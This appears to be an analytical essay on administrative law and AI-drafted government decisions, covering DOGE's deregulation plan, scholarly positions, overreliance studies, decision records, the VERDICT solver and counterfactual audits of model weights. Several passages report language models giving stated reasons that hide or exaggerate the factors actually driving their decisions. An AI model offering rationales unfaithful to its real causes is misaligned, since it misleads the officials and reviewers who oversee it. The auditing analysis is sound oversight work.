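In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis respond to a proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The proposal came from DOGE, the body that cancelled the humanities grants. It allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated deregulation plan, and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

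Opponents of counting generated text as reasons argue that existing American law already rules it out. Agencies must consider the relevant evidence and comments, which implies that someone deliberates. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments may breach that duty. An agency that bases a rule on a mathematical model must also explain and defend the model's assumptions. By analogy, an agency that uses a language model should explain how it chose the model, prompted it and tested the results.

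Ascher and Lewis also worry about prejudgement. An official can be disqualified for having an "unalterably closed mind", although Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which this happened. A prompt can fix the conclusion before the model processes any comments, whereas even a stubborn official could still change their mind.

Ascher and Lewis treat substantive human involvement as a minimum, and they leave open what the law requires when an agency uses AI for less of the work. The main gap in their argument is that they do not say how an agency or a judge would recognise enough involvement, although twelve minutes is clearly too little for a national regulation.

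In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude try to distinguish AI that helps experts find information from AI that does an agency's reasoning. When experts use AI to summarise documents or find facts with their sources, they can review and control the results, much as they can with Google or the legal database Westlaw. But when an agency has AI draft a new rule from the evidence, they argue, it hands its reasoning to a system that cannot explain itself, so judges should examine the model more closely or reject its use. They also want closer scrutiny when Congress has left the agency a choice between values, or when rights or safety are at stake. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who have arrived in the country alone.

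The line between summarising and reasoning is not entirely clear. A summary of 10,000 comments on a proposed rule has to leave most of them out, and deciding which objections deserve a mention is part of judging the rule.

### Coglianese: a tested tool may decide

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese is the most willing to let a machine decide. On this view, an agency may rely on a well-tested AI tool for important tasks and even, in theory, to help make policy. If tests show that the tool performs better than people, the agency can justify using it, and deliberately ignoring it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

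On this view, the agency's main justification is the evidence that the system works. This argument is serious because an applicant may be better off with an accurate system than with an official who writes sincere reasons for a wrong decision. But a success rate does little to help an applicant challenge a particular decision. If the building authority says its system is right 97 times out of 100, the applicant still needs to know about the two metres to find out whether this decision is one of the three wrong ones.

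Coglianese would not let an agency rely on an AI tool's success rate for a one-off policy choice. ChatGPT recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60, and gave confident reasons. But the agency basically sets one national standard for each pollutant, so it has no series of similar decisions from which to calculate ChatGPT's success rate. The agency would still have to study the health effects and compare the alternatives.

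DOGE had a model pick out contracts at veterans' hospitals that did not directly support patient care. Some of the contracts it flagged were for critical safety equipment. The DOGE employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Many decisions fall between setting ozone limits and tasks with a checkable answer. An agency decides thousands of asylum claims, but usually cannot find out which claimants told the truth. It could compare a model's decisions with those of experienced officials, but this would measure agreement rather than accuracy, and a model that repeated the officials' mistakes could still score well.

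Ascher and Lewis, like Coglianese, quote a judicial statement that responsibility for a policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese thinks an agency can meet that condition by validating the tool, while Ascher and Lewis think its staff must also deliberate.

### Salem: the agency may adopt a reason it cannot see

Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, starts from the rule that an agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. If a model's recommendation depends on such a factor, an agency that follows the recommendation unknowingly relies on that factor too. Amazon abandoned a recruitment model that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A manager who followed its advice could have written respectable reasons for rejecting those applicants.

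Salem compares this with pretext, in which an official hides the real reason behind an acceptable one. The comparison is useful, although the people using the model may not have intended to deceive anyone.

In the building case, Salem would object that the applicant's street influenced the draft. Pesch could reply that the official relied only on the distance. If the three-metre rule allows no exceptions, Pesch has the better argument, because any competent official would have had to refuse. But if the authority can waive the rule, Salem's argument is better, because the applicant might have received a waiver with a different address, and checking the distance would not have revealed this to the official.

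Salem overstates the problem in claiming that an agency has no way of knowing what a model considered. As with planted cues, the authority can change the street on the application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes, though this will reveal only the influences the authority thinks to test.

### People also misreport their reasons

Human officials cannot always identify their own motives either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 people in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because they looked from left to right and held off choosing until the end. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked.

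In another study that Nisbett and Wilson discussed, students judged a job applicant from a file in which researchers had varied details such as her appearance. The students were mostly wrong about which details had influenced them, though they were more accurate about their judgments of her intelligence. Their accounts closely matched the guesses of people who had not judged the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about what makes a sensible reason. A language model asked to justify a score may produce its explanation in a similar way.

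Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

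Participants noticed 13% of the switches at once, and no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion are counted. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, about as specifically and confidently as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings.

These experiments involved quick choices with nothing at stake. An official who had spent a morning on a file would probably notice if someone changed the refusal to an award. But the experiments undermine the idea that a sincere human account of a decision is necessarily faithful, so unfaithfulness alone cannot disqualify a model's text.

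Salem answers that courts tolerate this weakness in people because they have no alternative, while agencies can choose not to use AI. That is fair, but if people do the job worse, having that choice does not settle which an agency should use. Salem also answers that institutions surround officials with safeguards, including oaths of office, whistleblower protections and freedom of information laws. Officials can also face questions and sanctions, and a court can hold an agency to what its officials wrote.

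### Which safeguards survive the signature

Questioning is better at establishing what a witness did than what influenced them. The shoppers answered a direct question about position sincerely but wrongly, so cross-examination would probably not have exposed its influence. But witnesses usually know what they did. A lawyer can ask the building official whether they opened the plans, just as lawyers asked the DOGE staff whether they had read the humanities applications. Such questions still work when a model writes the draft, but the official cannot explain why the draft omitted the exemption for corner plots.

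American judges seldom let lawyers question officials about how they reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the agriculture secretary at trial about how he had studied the record before setting prices at a stockyard. It compared him to judges, whom nobody may question about how they reached a judgment. Later cases allow exceptions, for instance after a strong showing of bad faith.

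In principle, the authority can still discipline an official who signs a false letter, even if the official did not write it. The threat of discipline encourages careful checking only if mistakes are discovered, and omissions often are not. It is also unfair to punish an official for missing an error if the manager allowed five minutes for a file that takes an hour to read.

The rule that holds an agency to its original grounds applies whoever drafted them. But it constrains the agency less if the first letter lists ten grounds, and a model can generate ten as easily as one. Decisions may also become less consistent between cases. An official who refused a waiver last week to protect a neighbour's light may remember this when a similar application arrives, but a model that drafts each letter separately can't take that refusal into account unless the authority gives it the earlier decisions.

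Salem's safeguards depend on someone knowing the real reason for a decision. A colleague might find out that an official refused a permit because of the applicant's street, and report it. But if the street influenced only the model, there may be nobody who could report it. Freedom of information requests could still reveal prompts and drafts if the agency kept them.

### Two rulings about sources that could not be found

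In 2026, two judges dealt with official texts that relied on non-existent sources. The first case, *Horvath v. Canada*, concerned a Hungarian man who received refugee status in Canada in 2016. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the Refugee Protection Division revoked that status in 2024 because of a conviction in Hungary for harassing his ex-partner. The man said he had not known of the conviction and that his former police colleagues had invented the charges.

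Refugee law excludes people who have committed a serious non-political crime before admission, so the Division had to decide whether harassment was serious enough. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts "have consistently held" that it was, but did not name the case, and the Federal Court could not find the quotation in any of its decisions. Fleury (2026), in *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR*, also describes the quotation as the Division's authority on the central question.

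On 3 November, Judge Angus Grant found several errors and sent the case back for a new decision. Grant would have overlooked a missing citation to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase without a source, but this quotation appeared to settle the point the Division had to decide.

Nobody in the case raised the use of AI. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that he doubted AI was involved and thought the Division had carelessly misread the many cases the government had given it. The refugee board tells its members not to use AI in their decisions.

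The second case concerned American grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required grant holders to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the body functions in good health. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), drawing on a sworn statement by a lawyer for the plaintiffs, reports that the funding notices cited seven articles to support the requirement. Two of the articles did not exist. Three citations gave real authors but the wrong journals, and similar articles by those authors did not support the department's claims. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

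Judge Christopher Cooper wrote on 19 August that the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This remark describes what the errors look like and is not a finding that HHS used AI.

*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted the plaintiffs only part of what they wanted. It blocked the new policy until a final ruling but left the cancellation of existing grants in place for the time being. The citations were one of several problems. HHS also had not defined terms such as "DEI" or justified requiring every project to promote abstinence. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* notes that the ruling does not decide the final outcome. According to Georgetown Law's list of filings, the two sides argued in mid-September over whether HHS must hold the funds.

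Crosscheck points out that the false citations appeared where HHS most needed evidence. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for copying programmes that rigorous studies had found effective. The department admitted in its notice that there were hardly any national standards for teaching body literacy, a gap that accurate footnotes would have made easier to see.

Both judges could ask whether the source existed and supported the point, and neither had to find out who or what wrote the text. A careless person fails that test just as a model does. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that some of the Canadian court's own decisions contain inaccurate citations and that its chief justice has promised to review those decisions.

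The test would not have caught a machine-written decision that nobody had read if its citations were accurate. Courts care more about authorship when the law gives the decision to a particular person. The humanities grant terminations failed partly because DOGE had made the decisions, and the Australian minister in *Tickner* lost because he had relied on a summary. In both cases, the judges looked at who had made or considered the decision rather than who had typed the reasons.

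### Whether a rationale helps a reviewer catch mistakes

Pesch's position works only if officials notice when a draft is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice such errors, mostly with volunteers doing short tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the final answers more accurate than showing how confident the system was.

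Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to an official's work in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some had no help, some read Wikipedia passages and others read an explanation by ChatGPT.

| Help given | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59% | 49% |
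| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% |

On average, the explanation was as useful as the source passages, and people read it faster. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people would have done better with no help. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would miss this. People given both the passages and the explanation did no better than those given the passages alone. When ChatGPT instead argued both sides, people relied less on its mistakes but also benefited less when it was right.

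Trained professionals can also be misled by AI advice that comes with an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing trouble from written descriptions. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image of the areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, which could have warned them that it was using irrelevant features. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. These explanations were images, so written reasons might have a different effect.

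Explanations do help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. An official can check "The house is two metres from the boundary, as shown on page 3" by looking at that page, but has to make the whole judgement again to check "The effect on the neighbour's light would be unacceptable".

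When officials see the draft also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports an experiment with 199 people. Some used designs that made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion. This group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An authority could have officials note a provisional decision before opening the draft, though this would save less time and the officials might resent it.

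None of these participants was signing a decision they might have to defend, and an official in that position might take more care. Newer models also produce fewer bad drafts than the ChatGPT of 2023, but an official who has approved two hundred good drafts may be less alert when the next one is wrong.

### Cause, justification and thought

Much of the disagreement arises because people expect the same text both to justify a decision and to explain how it was made. Wang distinguishes between generating a rationale and explaining a decision. An official can test a rationale against the file and the rules, but testing an explanation requires evidence about the process, such as the result of running the system again with a different address.

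Legal requirements vary in whether they concern a decision's justification or its causes. A court that asks whether a chain of analysis holds together is mainly testing the justification. American lenders, by contrast, must state the factors that actually led to a refusal. Causes also matter in discrimination law, so the same building refusal could be sound under the three-metre rule but unlawful if the applicant was denied a waiver because their street served as a proxy for their ethnic origin.

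Pesch's argument is sound when the law requires only a justification and the official can check it. Salem is right to want more than a justification when it matters what caused the decision. Pasquale wants a person to have thought about the applicant's case, and neither a perfect justification nor a perfect account of the model's calculations would satisfy that demand. Ascher and Lewis make a similar demand of agencies, but derive it from the duty to consider evidence and comments.

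### Proving that an official agreed

Even scholars who accept adoption in principle have to explain how anyone would verify it. In 1936, five years before it disapproved of questioning the secretary, the Supreme Court held in the same stockyard dispute that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. Together, the two rulings require officials to consider the evidence but make it hard to find out whether they did.

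Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits", random checks on whether officials thought about what they signed. Pasquale reports that Samaha doubts they would work well. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and then detect it, the audits would cost money, and the courts that want more thought usually have no power to set them up.

Evidence can more easily disprove than prove that an official adopted a draft's reasons as their own. Nobody can seriously consider a public comment in 0.01 seconds, but an official who kept a file open for an hour may not have been reading it, and one who changed a few words may only have corrected the grammar. The best sign of adoption is probably that the official can explain the decision without the draft and say what would have changed their mind, but someone has to question the official to find this out.

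When evidence is missing, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. American courts generally presume that officials have done their duty, so an applicant who suspects that nobody read the file will usually lose without evidence. Ascher and Lewis would require an agency that relies on a language model to justify that choice and explain why the results are reliable. The building authority would then have to defend its use of the model, even if the applicant could not prove that the official had signed without looking.

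## Records designed for decisions made by machines

To prove how it reached a decision, an agency needs evidence from when the decision was made, and a signed letter is weak evidence if a model may have drafted it. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed better records, some that log the whole process and others that set out a single decision in a fixed form. An agency could also have a program make the decision by explicit logic, so that the program's steps explain the result. Auditors can also disregard the written reasons and study a large number of a model's decisions to infer which factors affect them.

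### Logging the whole process

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that an organisation should keep records from every stage of an automated process: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. They call this approach reviewability. For a benefit system, the records might include the supplier's contract, test results, the inputs and outputs for each claim, and any complaints.

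This helps when the cause of a bad decision lies outside the claimant's file. Suppose a model wrongly refuses people with epilepsy because nobody included epilepsy in the test cases. A reviewer could find that omission in the test records but not in a refusal letter. However, reviewability leaves each organisation to work out what to record and in what format. Someone investigating one refusal may have to piece together what happened from several departments' records. A log can show that a case manager opened the doctor's letter at 10:14 and approved the refusal at 10:15, but not what they thought of the letter.

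From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems, including those for benefit claims. Such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how they work. The article does not require the log to contain reasons for individual decisions. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, though the system's purpose or another law may require longer. A log kept for only six months would have been gone by the time the British tribunal heard a disability benefit appeal four years after the refusal.

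### How staff respond to record-keeping

A log is useful only if staff do not tamper with it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about administrative work.

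But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes" to information before an audit so that it met their performance targets, and reversing the changes afterwards. Brandes reports that some respondents described falsification, but Chappidi and colleagues list it only as something staff may do, and do not count how many respondents had seen it. They recruited respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the survey cannot show how common any of this is.

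A log that kept every earlier value and the time of each change would have exposed the edits made before that audit. Keeping the log separate from staff appraisals would also help. In the survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and this use gives employees a motive to adjust them.

### Ten questions about one refusal

Brandes proposes that the person or body responsible for a decision make a record of that single decision when issuing it. The record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader, using only the record and the documents it cites, can explain the decision, see what it can be relied on for, repeat it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. If a record leaves any of them unanswered, the reader loses at least one of the uses.

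Brandes separates four properties of a record that are easy to confuse:

- Conformance concerns its form, such as whether every answer is filled in and the dates are in a possible order.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to use.
- Fidelity means that the record is true.
- Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can describe a wrong decision, and may be what lets a reviewer find the mistake.

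Here is a short record of a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to refuse an invented claimant the mobility part of Personal Independence Payment.

| Question | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What did she ask for? | The mobility part, claimed on 2 March | Machine: compare with the claim form |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | She reports walking 30 metres; the assessor estimates 100 | Reader: see whether the two documents really conflict |
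| What material did the decision use? | Questionnaire, assessor's report, doctor's letter | Machine: confirm all three are in the file. Outside evidence: find out whether anyone opened them |
| Who or what decided? | A case manager, after a model recommended 4 points | Outside evidence: system logs and questions to the case manager |
| Which rule, applied how? | Walking more than 50 and up to 200 metres scores 4. The assessor's estimate is preferred because the assessor watched her walk | Reader: judge the argument. Outside evidence: find out whether this was the actual ground |
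| What was the result? | 4 points out of the 8 needed; refused on 20 April | Machine: check the total against the threshold |
| What does the refusal not establish? | That she was dishonest or is fit for work | Reader: judge whether this prevents likely misunderstandings |
| What must stay true? | Her walking does not get worse | Outside evidence: later medical reports |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The total and the model's recommendation, yes; the choice between the two estimates, no | Machine: add the points and rerun the saved model |
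| How can she challenge it? | Ask DWP to reconsider by 20 May, with any new evidence of how far she can walk | Machine: check the deadline. Reader: judge whether she could act on it |

The entry on who decided separates the model's recommendation from the case manager's adoption of it, which is useful because a refusal letter normally gives only the result. But the record could look the same even if the case manager never opened the doctor's letter. Checking the document system's access log could expose the false entry, since the case manager does not write that log.

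### The false record that passed every check

Brandes tested how much a computer can check using a schema, a template that specifies which fields a record must have and what type of value each must hold. The test used 164 versions of three invented records, and each version had one deliberate defect.

| Defect | Versions | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---:|---:|
| A required field deleted | 51 | 51 |
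| An answer left empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| A contradiction between fields, such as citing unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

The schema even accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. Three further checks caught the defects that the schema missed, as expected, because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks. The total of 51 out of 164 does not estimate how many errors a schema would catch in real records.

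Another invented record is more informative. In it, annotators had split two to one over whether to label a product as a medical device, and a model had sided with the minority. Brandes rewrote the record to show that everyone agreed. The false version passed every check, and a reviewer could discover the change only by comparing it with the annotation platform's own log.

The other record was truthful, but the decision it described was wrong. A system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after patients began to enrol. The record also passed every check, but a reader could see from its dates that the change came too early for the rule to apply. Because an honest record lets readers find mistakes like this, it is much more useful than a tidy record that hides them.

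All these records were synthetic. Brandes alone wrote them and did not test whether other people could use them to understand or challenge a decision. The format is also easy to fill with stock phrases. For example, the sample records gave the same instructions for challenging a disputed label as for challenging the approval of a piece of software.

### The EU's database of platform decisions

Real records have the same weakness. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. Platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

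Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with the ten questions. The fields can hold full answers to four: what material the platform considered, who decided, which rule applied and how, and what restriction followed. They can hold partial answers about what someone alleged and what the decision does not establish. No field covers why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The law requires the statement sent to the user to explain how to seek redress, so the lack of a field for challenges is a gap in the public copy.

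Brandes then examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, even though the format has a field for this. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked such an explanation. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted copying the decision date into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement.

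A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, so the sample is a poor guide to the billions of others. But the examples support the warning that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer".

### Letting a logic solver decide

A more ambitious design takes the decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A language model first turns a trial's entry requirements into logical conditions, such as "aged at least 18", then looks for the matching facts in the patient's record. If a fact is missing, it applies a stated policy or leaves the condition open.

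A solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision. It returns a trace of the logic and a list of assumptions about missing facts. A related program finds the smallest set of facts that, if changed, would reverse the decision. Finally, a language model puts the results into ordinary prose.

The points rule in the benefit claim is simple enough to show the idea:

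award if walking points + journey-planning points ≥ 8

The claimant has 4 + 0 = 4 points, so the solver refuses the claim. Either 8 points for walking or 4 for journey planning would reverse the result. The explanation includes the only ground the solver used, so no other ground is hidden. If the facts are right, the explanation also has recourse validity.

VERDICT, using GPT-4.1, matched reference answers from a panel of GPT-5 judges on 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used only a language model. Using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT matched human judgements on 83.8% of 363 pairs.

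The solver's larger advantage was consistency. The researchers gave two language-model systems an explicit policy for missing information. Even when the systems applied the policy to each condition separately, they reached the decision it required in only 71% to 81% of cases. A solver always reaches that decision once the facts are fixed.

The researchers also tested whether the stated grounds controlled the outcome. They used GPT-5 to remove those grounds from the records of patients a system had rejected, then ran the system again. Changing the facts directly inside the solver reverses the decision every time by construction. When GPT-5 edited the records instead, VERDICT reversed 84.3% of its decisions, compared with 65.0% for the best language-model system and 26.6% for the worst.

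That lead is uncertain. A clinician judged only seven of 15 sampled edits for VERDICT to be valid. After the researchers corrected for invalid edits, VERDICT's rate was 80.9% (95% confidence interval, 56% to 95%) and the best language-model system's rate rose to 72.7% (65% to 82%), so the difference could be due to chance.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to get a complete trace. The software sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that applies determines the result. In a condensed trace for one variant, 13 rules did not apply and the fourteenth did, so the software selected the variant for further study. A program also checks in advance that each rule uses a permitted kind of evidence. A benefit agency could use a similar check to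 reject any rule that relied on a claimant's postcode. So far, the software is a proof of concept in genetics.

### Where the solver's facts come from

The solver's proof starts only after a language model has turned the documents into facts. Suppose the doctor writes that the claimant can walk 100 metres "on a good day", and the model records only "100 metres". The solver will reject her claim and its trace will show no error, even if she can walk only 30 metres on most days.

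An audit of 348 trial requirements found that VERDICT had translated 94.3% of them fully correctly. The errors included mishandled negatives and omitted conditions. Separately, VERDICT lost part of a numerical range in at least four of the 40 trials, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". Translation errors changed ten of the 363 decisions, or 2.8%. But another language model carried out the audit, which did not cover the facts taken from patients' records.

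Missing information was a bigger problem, accounting for 31 of the 59 decisions in which VERDICT disagreed with the human judgements. Even when VERDICT reaches the correct answer, it may have very few facts. In the set of 552 pairs, it correctly declared a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung after confirming little more than his age and sex, and it listed 12 matters to check in person. Presuming eligibility when information is missing is sensible for inviting someone to screening, but a benefit agency that did the same would pay claims on very little evidence. If it presumed ineligibility instead, it would refuse people whose doctors' letters left out details. Someone still has to justify the choice of policy, because the solver can apply either one perfectly.

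*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* warns that people may trust a formal trace even when the extracted facts don't justify it. Showing the source sentence beside each fact would help an official quickly spot the phrase "on a good day", but, as with the asylum summaries, it would not reveal a fact that the model had left out. Because a language model writes the final explanation, an auditor should compare it with the solver's trace.

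### Inferring the weights from many decisions

Many decisions require judgement that nobody can reduce to a points rule, but an auditor can still examine how a model makes them by looking for patterns in the outcomes. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) estimates how much weight a model gives each factor, using only the cases and the model's decisions.

Suppose a model has decided 400 benefit claims, and its written reasons often cite the doctor's letter but never mention that some claimants used an interpreter.

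| Claims, 100 in each group | Awards |
|---|---:|
| Doctor's letter, no interpreter | 80 |
| Doctor's letter and interpreter | 50 |
| Neither | 50 |
| Interpreter, no doctor's letter | 20 |

With a letter and no interpreter, the odds of an award are 80 to 20, or 4. With both, they are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds fall by the same factor, from 1 to ¼, for claimants without a letter. An interpreter therefore divides the odds by four, and a letter multiplies them by four. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition:

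log-odds of an award = 1.39 × letter − 1.39 × interpreter

Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. Having an interpreter counts against a claimant exactly as much as a doctor's letter counts in their favour.

Weller and Barkett compare a model's weights with an organisation's using cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the relative weights are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. If the agency's policy gives the letter a weight of 1.39 and the interpreter none, the similarity is

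(1.39 × 1.39 + (−1.39) × 0) / (√(1.39² + 1.39²) × 1.39) ≈ 0.71

That might look respectable in a report even though the model penalises people for needing an interpreter, so an auditor should check the individual weights as well as the overall score.

In 1,000 cases on the right to a fair trial, the similarity between ten models and the European Court of Human Rights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Five of the models then judged old German credit applications. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of them and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet both were right about half the time. An agency that compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference in approval rates.

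The credit study also compared how much each factor influenced the models' decisions with how important the models said it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. But when Weller and Barkett gave the models the bank's historical weights to follow, its influence on Claude's decisions fell from 0.15 to 0.03, well below the bank's 0.13. A model's stated reasons can therefore exaggerate a factor's influence as well as hide it.

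This method needs many decisions, and it covers only the factors that somebody has coded. The version Weller and Barkett use also assumes that each factor has a separate effect, so it could miss a model that penalises claimants with interpreters only when the medical evidence is thin. A pattern does not prove a cause either, because claimants with interpreters might also have shorter medical histories, and the model might be responding to those.

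### Changing one fact in one file

The auditor can test that alternative by taking the 50 refused claims with both a letter and an interpreter, removing every reference to the interpreter, and running them again. If 30 become awards and the 50 existing awards stand, the total rises to 80, the same as for claimants with a letter and no interpreter. That would be strong evidence that the interpreter caused the gap. If only two change, the auditor should look for another difference between the files.

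The same test can help a single claimant, provided the auditor runs each version of the file several times. Suppose the model refuses her claim in 18 of 20 runs when the file mentions the interpreter and in 4 of 20 when it doesn't. Her estimated chance of refusal falls from 90% to 20%. That difference is evidence about her own case that she could not get from the refusal letter or the average weights.

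An auditor who deletes the interpreter from the form must also remove any other sign of one, such as a mention of a translated conversation in the doctor's letter, because the model may still respond to it. A person should check any edits made by a model, since the clinician in the VERDICT study rejected about half of the sampled edits that GPT-5 had made for that system. The agency must also have kept the inputs and the model version, which is a good reason to note in every decision record whether anyone can repeat the decision.

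Rerunning the model tests only its recommendation. If a case manager made the final decision, they might have rejected a bad recommendation or refused the claim even without one. An agency could test how much recommendations influence case managers by giving several of them the same file with different recommendations and comparing their decisions. If most follow whichever recommendation they receive, the entry naming a case manager as the decision-maker is formally correct, but the claimant learns little from it about who decided her claim.
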